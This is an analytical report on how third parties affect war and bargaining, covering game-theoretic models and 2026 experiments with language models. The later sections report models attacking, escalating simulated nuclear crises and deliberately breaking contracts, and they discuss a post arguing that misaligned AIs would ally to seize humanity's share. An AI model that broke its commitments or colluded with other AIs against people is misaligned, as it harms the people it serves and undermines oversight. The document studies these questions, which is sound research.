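| Rule of 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| B and A fight, C stays out | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All three fight | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

All three agents prefer a rule of 0.45 to a war between A and B, but under that rule A would do better by attacking C. All three prefer a rule of 0.3 to a war involving everyone, but under that rule B would do better by attacking A. Each war is a costly conflict, because some rule would be better for everyone, but no single rule prevents both wars.

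Gallop presents this as a cause of war that requires neither secrets nor commitment problems. That is correct if commitment means only keeping agreements, but the agents in this example also cannot make binding threats. If C could commit to joining any war that B starts against A, B would expect to lose 0.84 by attacking A. All three would then accept any rule between about 0.23 and 0.36. The war is therefore still a failure of commitment under the broader definition that Clifton and colleagues use. AI agents that could bind themselves might avoid it.

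If fighting reduced C's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.5, C would do better by joining a fight than by watching, so it would not need to commit in advance to joining. Increasing what one agent loses by fighting can therefore make war more likely, because that agent can no longer deter the others.

Secrecy can also keep the peace here. Suppose B doesn't know how much C would lose by fighting. If B thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that C will join, both A and B will accept a rule of 0.35. An inspection that revealed C's reluctance would start the war, even though inspections helped two agents whose secrets prevented a settlement.

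### How often this might happen

Gallop calculated the outcome for 6,888,000 combinations of aims, strengths and costs. War occurred in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. It was generally more common when the states wanted very different policies, and less common when their strengths were unequal. The 1.1% figure depends on which combinations Gallop chose, so it doesn't estimate how often real disputes would lead to war.

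In data on real disputes between states, 15% of those with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2% of those with only two. Among disputes with exactly three participants, the figure was about 10%. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a dispute that is already dangerous may draw in other states.

Gallop also considers alliances in which two states' combined strength exceeds the sum of their separate forces. If this advantage is small, the results hardly change. A larger advantage makes war rarer, but the wars that still happen involve more states.

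### One rule or a share

The problem disappears if the three agents are dividing a good. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and a war between two of them puts only their own shares at stake. If they divide the units in proportion to strength, and A and B each have strength 1 while C has strength 3, then A and B get 20 units each and C gets 60. If A attacked C, it would have a one-in-four chance of winning their combined 80 units. That chance is worth 20 units on average, which A already has, so A would only lose by fighting. The same is true of any other war among the three.

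Gallop confirms that with full information and binding agreements, three states can always find a division that all prefer to war. Gallop's model therefore fits disputes over a policy that affects everyone, such as whether Iran has a nuclear programme, rather than disputes over dividing territory, such as the partition of Poland among Prussia, Austria and Russia.

The same distinction applies to idealised AI agents. When A and B are dividing matter, a third agent that also wants some can receive a share. But if the three disagree about whether any agent anywhere may create minds that suffer, an agent that cares about every such mind won't be satisfied with a ban that covers only a third of the universe. Dividing territory settles a dispute over rules only if each agent mainly cares about what happens in its own part.

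Agents that disagree about a rule may still have other things to trade. In the example where deterrence fails, a rule of 0.38 is only 0.02 short of what A and B would each accept. If C can pay each of them 0.03 in resources that they value on the same scale, its total loss will be 0.28 + 0.06 = 0.34, much less than it would lose in either war. Gallop's offers include a policy but no payments. The danger is therefore greatest for agents that care about a single rule and almost nothing else.

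### Help that encourages arming

Even a third party that only wants to limit the damage can make war more likely if the others expect its help. Economists call this moral hazard. People take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a well-insured driver drives less carefully.

The question became pressing for governments after United Nations members accepted a responsibility in 2005 to protect people from atrocities such as genocide, even in other states. Some scholars, including Alan Kuperman, had already argued that the prospect of Western intervention encouraged escalation in the former Yugoslavia.

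*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models this problem with a government and a challenger, such as a rebel group. The challenger first decides in secret whether to arm. The government then makes a single offer, and they fight if the challenger refuses.

Suppose a government, A, and a challenger, B, are dividing 100 units. Arming uses up 5 of B's units. If B is armed, a war leaves 60 units and B has a 40% chance of winning them, so fighting is worth 24 units to B. If B is unarmed, a war leaves 80 units and B has a 20% chance of winning them, so fighting is worth 16. A therefore has two sensible offers: 24, which B always accepts, and 16, which B accepts only if it is unarmed.

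If A always offered 24, B would stay unarmed to save the 5 units, and A would then do better to offer 16. If A always offered 16, B would arm and fight, which would leave it with 24 − 5 = 19. So in equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour. A makes the low offer 62.5% of the time, and B arms about 17% of the time. War occurs when A makes the low offer to an armed B, which happens in 10.4% of cases.

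Suppose everyone expects C to repair some of the damage, so that 10 more units survive any war. For AI agents, C might do this by keeping backup copies of both sides' data. Arming is now worth more to B. A also loses less by making a low offer to an armed rival, 30 units instead of 40. B now arms 25% of the time. A becomes more cautious and makes the low offer only half the time, but the chance of war still rises to 12.5%.

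C's relief doesn't even leave the two sides better off in total. Without it, A expects 76 units and B expects 19. With it, A expects 72 and B expects 23, so their total is 95 either way. C gives away 10 units in one case out of eight, but the extra arming and fighting use up the benefit.

### Which kinds of help reduce the risk

Other interventions have very different effects in the same example. The figures below follow from the formulas in the paper.

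| What B and A expect | B arms | A makes the low offer | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17% | 63% | 10.4% |
| 10 more units survive any war | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| B's chance of winning rises by 5 points, armed or not | 15% | 71% | 10.6% |
| B's chance of winning rises by 5 points, only if armed | 22% | 45% | 9.8% |
| Arming uses up 3 units instead of 5 | 17% | 38% | 6.3% |
| Arming uses up 7 units instead of 5 | 17% | 88% | 14.6% |
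| Inspections reveal whether B is armed 30% of the time | 17% | 46% when an inspection fails | 5.4% |

If a third party helps the challenger, B, only when B is armed, for example by sending advisers who are useful only to a trained force, B arms more often. But A responds by making the low offer much less often, and war becomes less likely. Helping B whether or not it is armed makes war slightly more likely.

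Reconstruction aid raises the risk even if C limits it to the most destructive wars. If 10 more units survive only the wars that an armed B fights, the chance of war rises to 11.9%. (Two passages in the paper say that such aid would reduce the risk, but its formal result indicates the opposite.)

Surprisingly, cheaper weapons reduce the risk of war, so Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American weapons for Taiwan could help keep the peace. The exception is when arming uses up more than 8 units, because then B never arms and there is no war.

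This conclusion depends on A adjusting its offers exactly as the theory predicts. If arming used up 3 units instead of 5 but A still made the low offer 62.5% of the time, B would expect 21 units if it armed and 19 if it didn't. B would therefore always arm, and 62.5% of disputes would end in war. Meirowitz and colleagues get the same results when B can choose any level of arming up to a maximum, provided that the units used up and the benefits both rise linearly with the level of arming. Simulations of some other cases give the same results. But none of this tests whether real governments or existing AI systems respond to small changes in incentives as precisely as the model requires.

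Inspections look like a safer policy. If they succeed 30% of the time, they roughly halve the risk of war. If they succeed 62.5% of the time, A makes the generous offer whenever an inspection fails, and war never occurs. A gains from the inspections, but B expects 19 units with or without them, so B has little reason to support them in advance. Once B has decided whether to arm, it may have a reason to obstruct them.

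Making peace easier to negotiate can also encourage arming. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) describe a destructive war as a kind of punishment for entering a dispute. An institution that makes disputes less likely to end in war weakens that punishment, which may offset some of its benefit. C should therefore judge its policy by how many disputes it causes as well as how many it settles.

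### Does expected help change only the terms?

Cetinyan (2002), in *Ethnic Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Intervention*, disputes the usual argument about moral hazard. If both sides know that outsiders will support a minority, the government should offer that minority better terms. Expected help should therefore change the settlement but not how often the minority rebels.

Fearon's model supports this. In the earlier example with a prize of 100 units, both sides accept any division that gives A between 50 and 70. If C's promised support for B lowers A's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, the range becomes 30 to 50. B gets a better deal, but the range is still 20 units wide.

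Cetinyan also found support in data on minorities around the world, in which weak groups rebelled about as often as strong ones. If the argument is right, mistreatment should not increase with outside intervention on a group's behalf, since a government has most reason to treat well the groups that can call on help.

The two models give different results because they differ in what the government knows. In Cetinyan's argument, A can see how strong B is and adjust its offer. Meirowitz and colleagues let B arm in secret, so A cannot tell which offer is high enough. But their results also support part of the objection, because the relief in the example moved 4 units from A to B without changing the combined total for A and B.

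Also, if A expects C's help to make B stronger next year, A may attack before the help arrives, even if neither side has any secrets.

### Help for one side

Most outside help in civil conflicts favours one side. *Third-Party Intervention in Conflicts and the Indirect Samaritan's Dilemma* (Amegashie, 2009) cites a count in which 140 of 213 interventions between 1918 and 1994 were clearly biased. It also cites evidence that biased interventions were better than neutral ones at ending conflicts.

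In Amegashie's model, a third party's help for one side can lead the other side to arm more, whereas the usual worry is that biased help makes the side receiving it reckless. Suppose C supports A against B but doesn't know how strong B is. The fight has two periods, and C can help only in the second. Its help would achieve less against a strong B, so B has a reason to look strong. In some equilibria, B therefore invests more in weapons in the first period than it otherwise would, and C reduces its help or withdraws.

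For example, suppose C's help to A would take 10 units from B, and B can deter C by spending 4 more units on weapons. B gains 6 units by exaggerating its strength, while A loses C's help and faces a better-armed enemy. A may know that B is bluffing, but in Amegashie's model it has no credible way to convince C, even though A and C are allies.

C could remove B's reason to bluff by committing in advance to a fixed amount of help, whatever happens in the first period. This is clearly useful if every type of B would arm equally, because C would learn nothing from watching. If strong and weak types would arm differently, C would give up information about whether its help was worthwhile, and could end up worse off.

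Amegashie points out that comparing a conflict before and after an intervention can make the help look more effective than it was. This happens when the conflict gets worse because people expect biased help, then gets better when the help arrives. An AI agent that watched a few such conflicts and copied the helper could overestimate the help in the same way.

### When a partisan makes or breaks the peace

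A partisan can keep the peace by protecting an agent that already holds the prize. *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict* (Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin, 2025) models a powerful third party that uses a resource, such as oil, and would lose access to it if an aggressor took over.

In the simplest version, B holds the resource and A can attack. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning if C stays out, and no chance if C defends B. Fighting would make A and C each lose between 0 and 40 units, whoever wins. Each loss is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and A learns both before it decides. A attacks only if its own loss would be less than half the value of the resource and C's would be more than half.

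| Value of the resource | Chance of attack without C | Chance of attack with C |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 25% | 19% |
| 40 units | 50% | 25% |
| 60 units | 75% | 19% |
| 80 units | 100% | 0% |

A more valuable prize tempts A more, but it also gives C more reason to defend the prize. So with C present, war is most likely over prizes of middling value. In a fuller version, C can support either side. A valuable resource also makes its holder stronger, so C tends to side with the holder when the resource is valuable enough. Battiston and colleagues apply the model to American oil interests in the Middle East, among other cases. A and B can't bargain in the simple version, so it may overstate how often they would fight without C.

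A third party that favors one side can also cause a fight, as in *War and Peace*, where Chang, Potter and Sanders take the third party's choice of ally as given. The arithmetic of the bargaining range shows how such a third party could prefer either a war or a settlement.

In the earlier 100-unit dispute, A has a 60% chance of winning, B needs at least 30 units to settle, and A will concede up to 50. Now suppose C gains 60 units if B wins the whole prize and nothing otherwise, perhaps because B would then impose a rule that C wants. A war is worth 0.4 × 60 = 24 units to C. If C offers B 21 units to fight, B will need at least 51 units to settle. A will concede only 50, so A and B go to war.

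A and B cannot pay C to stop, because settling would save them only 20 units and C expects 24 from the war. The war does not meet the definition of a costly conflict used for A and B alone, because C prefers it to anything they could offer. If C would gain only 40 units from B's victory, the war would be worth 16 units to it, less than the 20 that A and B would save by settling, so C could not pay enough to break the peace.

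The result changes if C benefits from every unit that B holds. Suppose C gains half a unit for each one. A war leaves B with 30 units on average, which gives C 15. The settlements that A and B would accept leave B with 30 to 50, which gives C 15 to 25, so C would support a settlement. A partisan is most likely to cause a fight when it gains only from total victory, just as three agents are most likely to fight when they want one rule for everyone.

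### Choosing the winning side

The examples so far assume that C knows which side it will support. In *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, Powell lets a third party choose. Two sides fight until one gives up, and neither knows how long the other can last. The third party cares which of them wins, but if it takes sides, it also wants to back the winner.

These two wishes can conflict. Suppose C values B's victory at 10 units and having supported the winner at another 8, and C's help adds 10 percentage points to its ally's chance of winning. If A and B are evenly matched, supporting B is worth 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 units to C and supporting A is worth 8.8, so C supports B. If B's chance without C is only 30%, supporting B is worth 7.2 units and supporting A is worth 8.4, so C supports A even though it would prefer B to win.

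C changes sides when B's chance falls below 37.5%. If a small setback lowers that chance from 38% to 37%, C's switch cuts B's chance with C's involvement included from 48% to 27%. A sudden shift this large can itself prevent a settlement, as it does when one agent expects another to overtake it. B also has a strong reason to exaggerate its early successes, much like the enemy in Amegashie's model.

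Powell finds a "boomerang" effect that tends to make third parties' choice of side unpredictable and coalitions unstable. The model is also a reason to be cautious about the historical evidence on intervention. If third parties join the side they expect to win, that side will win more often even when their help makes no difference.

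## Language models offered attack, mediation and contracts

Most of the evidence so far about attacks and third parties comes from theory, real wars or experiments with people. In 2026 several research groups tested language models in similar situations. In some experiments the models could attack each other, and in others they could hand their decisions to a mediator or sign a contract.

### Attack or do nothing

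Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play a game that could end in war. In each period, all agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The instructions ranked the outcomes in the same order as a prisoner's dilemma, without giving numbers. The best outcome was attacking while the other agent did nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally doing nothing and being attacked.

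In the basic version, two agents played without knowing how many periods there would be. One variation added a third agent, another told two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and another let two agents send each other messages. Each model played 20 games of each version against copies of itself, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in war. (The rates for single models follow from the results that Chupilkin reports with one model left out at a time.)

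| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the rules. In the basic version, GPT-5 nearly always went to war and Sonnet never did.

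### What the third agent changed

Chupilkin concludes that a third agent makes conflict more likely, as some theories of international relations predict. But part of the increase arises because three agents have more chances to start a war than two. If each agent attacked independently with a probability of 41%, war would occur in 65% of two-agent games and 79% of three-agent games. The second figure is close to the 81.3% that Chupilkin observed with three agents.

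This calculation treats four very different models as one, which makes it seem that the third agent hardly affected the others' behaviour. Repeating the calculation for each model predicts war in 99% of three-agent games for GPT-5, 97% for Gemini, 88% for GPT-5 Mini and none for Sonnet. These predictions average 71%, about ten percentage points below the actual rate.

Most of that gap comes from Sonnet, which had no wars in 20 two-agent games and six in 20 three-agent games. Luck may explain part of the difference, because a model that went to war in 10% of two-agent games would have a 12% chance of playing 20 of them without a war. The same calculation would predict war in 15% of its three-agent games.

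Counting attackers is a better test than the rate of war, which could hardly rise further for GPT-5 and Gemini. In the two-agent games, 79 of 160 agents attacked (49%), compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-agent games. The models were therefore more willing to attack when there were three of them.

They had some reason to, because if each rival has a 50% chance of attacking, an agent that does nothing is safe half the time against one rival but only a quarter of the time against two.

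The third agent in this game was a combatant with the same options and risks as the other two. It could not stay out of a war, protect anyone or pay for peace, so the experiment is not evidence about bystanders like C. No agent could propose a division or a shared rule, so the game does not test Fearon's bargaining range or Gallop's model of three states. It comes closest to the problem of striking first when negotiation is impossible.

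### Known endings and unread messages

When the agents knew that the game would last ten periods, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Chupilkin attributes this to backward induction, which means reasoning from the last period to the first. Attacking is better in period ten whatever the other agent does, so both agents will attack then. That seems to leave no reason to hold back in period nine or any earlier period. Some of the models wrote out this argument before they attacked.

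Whether the argument is correct depends on whether the benefits of peaceful periods add up, which the instructions left open. Suppose they do, and the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points per period. An agent that attacks in the first period gets at most 3 points, because the game then ends. If both agents wait until the last period to attack, each gets 9 × 2 + 1 = 19 points. Waiting until then is an equilibrium, but so is attacking at once.

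Peace unravels completely only if the final outcome is all that matters. In the textbook repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation unravels because a betrayal does not end the game. The models may have applied that familiar argument to a game with a different rule.

The effect of messages is also unclear, because agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards and 33 of the 34 wars in this version began in the first. The fall in the war rate from 65% to 42.5% therefore came almost entirely before any agent had read a message. Knowing that they could communicate later, or simply reading different instructions, seems to have made the models more peaceful.

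Chupilkin also notes that a single attacker started 79% of the wars in games with messages, compared with 48% in the basic version, and infers that communication is especially good at preventing mutual attacks. But the share of wars with a single attacker rises whenever agents attack less often. If the agents in each game had attacked independently, the lower rates of war alone would have raised that share to about 66%.

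In some messages, agents tried to establish shared rules. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that any agent wanting to end the peace should announce its attack one period in advance. This rule would have removed the advantage of surprise, but nothing forced agents to follow it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models a much wider choice of actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie about them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

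No model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

This suggests that committing first is a risky way to try to win a game of Chicken. If B behaves like Payne's models, A's credible demand for 60 of 100 units is more likely to start a war than to win a concession.

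Deadlines had a large effect here too. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell to a third and GPT-5.2's rose to three quarters. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so these rates are imprecise.

The design may have encouraged the models to fight. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a model trying to win had little reason to look for an outcome that suited both sides. People did not play the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models handled a simulated crisis between the United States and China much more aggressively than national security experts did.

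### How a mediator or a contract changes the game

The models in these experiments had no way to make an agreement binding. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four changes to a game that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember what happened. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another.
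- **Reputation:** players meet new partners in each round but can see how those partners have behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, following a rule that everyone knows in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how mediation and contracts work. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the unmodified game, a player earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

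Suppose that a mediator, like the machine in the earlier example of agents handing over control, cooperates for both players if both delegate to it but defects for a player that delegates alone. The table shows A's points.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 2 points by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself, so both delegating is again an equilibrium. A also never gets less by delegating than it would by defecting.

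Delegating is an equilibrium only because of the mediator's rule for a lone delegator. If the mediator cooperated on behalf of every player that delegated, A could defect against a delegating B and get 3 points instead of 2.

A contract can achieve the same result without a mediator. Suppose that both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. These are A's points after any payments:

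| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| A defects | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

A now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so cooperating is the dominant choice. Any payment above 1 point would be enough. If both players cooperate, neither pays anything.

Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can each support it in equilibrium. Repetition can too if another round is likely enough. Reputation can if, in addition, players see enough of their partners' full history. But it remains an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract or ignore the mediator and defect, so the theorem does not predict what real players will do.

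### What the models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. These three involved undercutting a competitor's price, sharing the returns on an investment and contributing to a common fund.

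In the unmodified games, the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The table gives average scores across the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. These scores are not rates of cooperation. The last column shows how often the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. This rate can be calculated from the average payoff because, in this version of the game, each choice to cooperate adds the same amount to the players' combined points.

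| Change to the game | Average score | Score after selection | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 77% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested | 41% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested | 36% |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 84% |

The selection column comes from a simulation of users repeatedly switching to the models that earned more. All six models began with equal shares of the population, and the more successful ones gained share over 1,000 steps.

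In the unmodified games, selection removed the remaining cooperators and lowered everyone's scores. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that failed to cooperate when cooperating would have raised their scores. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o often failed to delegate and scored only 0.24. This suggests that competition between developers need not destroy cooperation if the game's rules reward it. But the simulation only changed how common each model was and did not train any of them. A trained agent might find ways to exploit a mediator that these six models did not.

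Reputation worked surprisingly badly, and giving the models more information about past partners made it worse. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record at all. They also mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often with reputation than under the other arrangements. If this persists in newer models, AI agents that meet many rivals cannot rely on a good reputation to keep the peace.

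### Who designs the deal?

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, then one of the most popular was chosen at random. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The designs were worse in the other two games, mainly because of the weaker models.

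The experiment used a vote to choose one proposal, and no player could reject the voting rule. Tewolde and colleagues explain that if they had instead shown players all the proposals at once, the players would have struggled to coordinate on one. A and B would have to solve this problem of incompatible demands themselves.

The games also made agreement easier because each had an obvious cooperative outcome. Without one, A and B might both want a mediator but disagree about whether it should divide the stock 60–40 or 40–60.

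Contracts can also be unfair. Averaged over the four games, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too generous in its contracts with models that occasionally defect. In the game with a common fund, Claude averaged less than it would have got if everyone had defected, though this result varied widely between runs.

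### Contracts in code and in plain language

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models negotiate over a task that takes many steps. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue ones. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left at the end earns 5.

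The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but they did not have to keep their word. On average, the six models tested broke 32% of their promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, while the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94%.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before their first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into structured data, and the game carried it out automatically. A player that could not make a promised payment lost all its points. In a second version, the agreement remained an ordinary conversation. Each time a player moved, the other model reread the conversation and decided whether the contract covered that move.

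The automatic contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The two versions differed most on boards where neither player could finish without the other:

| Agreement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in plain language | 46% |
| Automatic contract | 79% |

Players with plain-language contracts thus did worse than players with no contract. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, so the terms themselves were not the problem. But each player needed help with two squares, and the contracts covered only about 1.3 per player. Players with plain-language contracts made about half as many further offers to trade, and usually cited their existing contract when refusing. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as a complete one. Two AI agents could make the same mistake with a peace treaty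 that left an important dispute unsettled.

On other boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed help. The red player would score 70 points by taking the shortest route. If it gave up 5 points to make one of the blue player's moves possible, the blue player's score would rise from 0 to 75. A third kind of contract let players promise each other up to 20 points for finishing, so any transfer of between 5 and 20 points to the red player would have left both better off.

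Without a contract, no model reached an outcome on these boards that was better for both players than playing alone. Automatic contracts for moves raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Bargaining theory predicts the reverse, because the stronger player could do without a deal and should have demanded a good share of the surplus. When players negotiated over points, some stronger players did use that advantage, and those that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract.

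The six models were older or smaller than the best available at the time, and each played only against a copy of itself. Better models might bargain harder on behalf of the stronger player.

### Promises that nobody enforces

Newer models do not necessarily keep their promises. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash in a simulation where a customer buys meals from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even ones. No court or judge enforces the contract.

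The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. The contracts were worst when ingredient prices and deliveries were very uncertain. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that were good for both sides on average. Unless prompted, the models did not include clauses for what to do if something went wrong. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better than the models.

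In a separate test of whether the models would keep a contract, Sajja and colleagues gave each model a ready-made contract and a partner that complied as long as the model did. The models broke the contract in 16–90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol did so most often as a customer, usually by withholding the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. An analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the caterers'.

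The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain these breaches. The models were acting rationally, since they had been told to maximise their own gains, and a customer that has received its last delivery loses nothing by refusing to pay. The argument from a known ending is correct here, because the caterer has no later week in which to respond.

As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke its word in nine games out of ten. It averaged 366 points, compared with 344 for a customer that kept its contracts. The extra 22 points were enough to make it cheat, although they were only a small part of the contract's total value. This matters for the proposal that two AIs should merge by transferring their resources in instalments, because the temptation to cheat remains at the last step.

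Enforcement would therefore not have needed to be severe. A fine of about 25 points for every broken contract would have cancelled the average gain from breaking one. If the caterer could prove only half the breaches, the fine would have had to be about 50 points.

Breaches also fell, to between 3% and 13%, when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. The models earned less as a result, and as caterers they earned much less than an ideal player that kept its contracts. For B to benefit from such an instruction, it would have to know that A had received it and that nobody would change it before the last payment, which is hard for a rival to verify.

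### Enforcing a contract against an attacker

A contract between agents that can go to war deters attack only if the fine is likely enough to be collected. In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract worked because each defector paid 2 points every time. If the payment instead goes through only with probability c, defecting against a cooperative player is worth 3 − 2c points on average, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating only if c is above one half. A larger fine could make up for weaker enforcement, but an attacker with 3 points can pay at most 3, so c would still have to be above one third.

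An attack can make enforcement less likely. If A attacks and wins, B may no longer exist to collect the fine, and A may be stronger than the enforcer. The enforcer also has to know who attacked first, and Payne's simulated accidents show that this can be unclear. The fine must also be in something that both agents value. An agent that cares only about one piece of territory may not accept any payment for losing it.

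The agents could avoid some of these problems by each depositing 2 points with C before they choose. If one defects, C gives the defector's deposit to the other agent, and the winner of a war cannot withhold points it has already deposited. The experiments with automatic contracts work similarly, since the game holds the points and cannot keep them.

However, C could keep both deposits and gain 4 points, so A and B can trust it only if it would lose more than that by cheating. A mediator that chooses for both players could also profit from cheating. A would gain 1 point if the mediator secretly defected on its behalf while still cooperating for B, so A could offer it a bribe of up to 1 point. A bystander that would lose a lot from a war between A and B has a reason to refuse the bribe and return the deposits, as long as it expects cheating to start that war.

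## People facing AI agents that can bargain with one another

Peace between two AI agents may be bad for everyone else, because the agents can settle efficiently by dividing something that belongs to a third party. That third party could be humanity, especially if AI agents find it much easier to bargain with one another than with people.

### Two against one

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two AI agents, A and B, and people are equally strong and share 100 units. Any two of them can seize everything from the third, but the attack destroys 20 units. The attacking pair can split the remaining 80, so each member can get 40 instead of the 33 it would get from an equal three-way split.

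Giving up part of their share would not make people safe. If people keep only 20 units and let A and B have 40 each, A and B gain nothing by attacking them. But people and A then hold only 60 units between them, so both could gain by attacking B. Every division has this problem, because the two parties with the smallest shares never hold more than 67 units between them and can get 80 by attacking the third.

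An equal split among three agents becomes stable once an attack destroys more than a third of the total. If an attack destroyed 40 of 100 units, two agents who attacked the third would have 60 left to share, which is less than the 67 they already hold.

Gallop, by contrast, found that three states that each fight for themselves can always divide a good in a way that all of them prefer to war. Alliances need not change this if they only add their members' strengths together. Two of three equal parties would then beat the third two times in three. If fighting destroyed 20 units and defeat left the pair with nothing, they would expect 2/3 × 80 = 53 units, less than the 67 they already hold. They would gain by attacking only if they won more than five times in six. The illustration has no stable division because a pair always wins.

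An agreement that bound all three parties would remove the danger, but they would have to make it before any two of them struck a separate deal.

### Would AIs take each other's side?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with goals their developers did not intend, would join forces, mainly because they could negotiate with each other faster. That would undermine some people's hope of staying safe by playing several such AIs off against one another.

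The post compares people to a tribe that tries to profit from the rivalry between two colonising nations. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, and one of them seriously considers the tribe's offer. But they meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. Between meetings with the tribe, they trade concessions on other matters, work out what the tribe is planning and make each other better offers. In the end they agree to exploit the tribe together.

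People might also be unable to join the AIs' best deal. If the AIs could specify their goals exactly, they could agree to build a joint successor that shared their values, known as a values handshake. People who could not specify their own values, or check whether the successor shared them, could not safely take part. An AI could help them but would then have to share the resources with one more party.

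This is a good reason to expect AIs to reach a deal with each other first, but they don't have to agree to attack people. In the illustration, an attack gives each AI only about 7 units more than an equal split. If each AI gains more than that from trading with people, and an attack would end the trade, neither has a reason to attack.

An AI may also care about people. A commenter on the post objected that partly aligned AIs would form a natural coalition around humanity, much as the Allies formed one around democracy in the Second World War. Suppose A values each unit that people hold half as much as one of its own. An equal split is worth 33 + 17 = 50 points to A. B can offer A at most about 47 units to join an attack on people and still keep its own third, so A refuses. But A and people would both gain by attacking B, so A's concern for people protects them in this example without bringing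 peace. If A valued people's units less than two fifths as much as its own, B could make an offer that A would accept.

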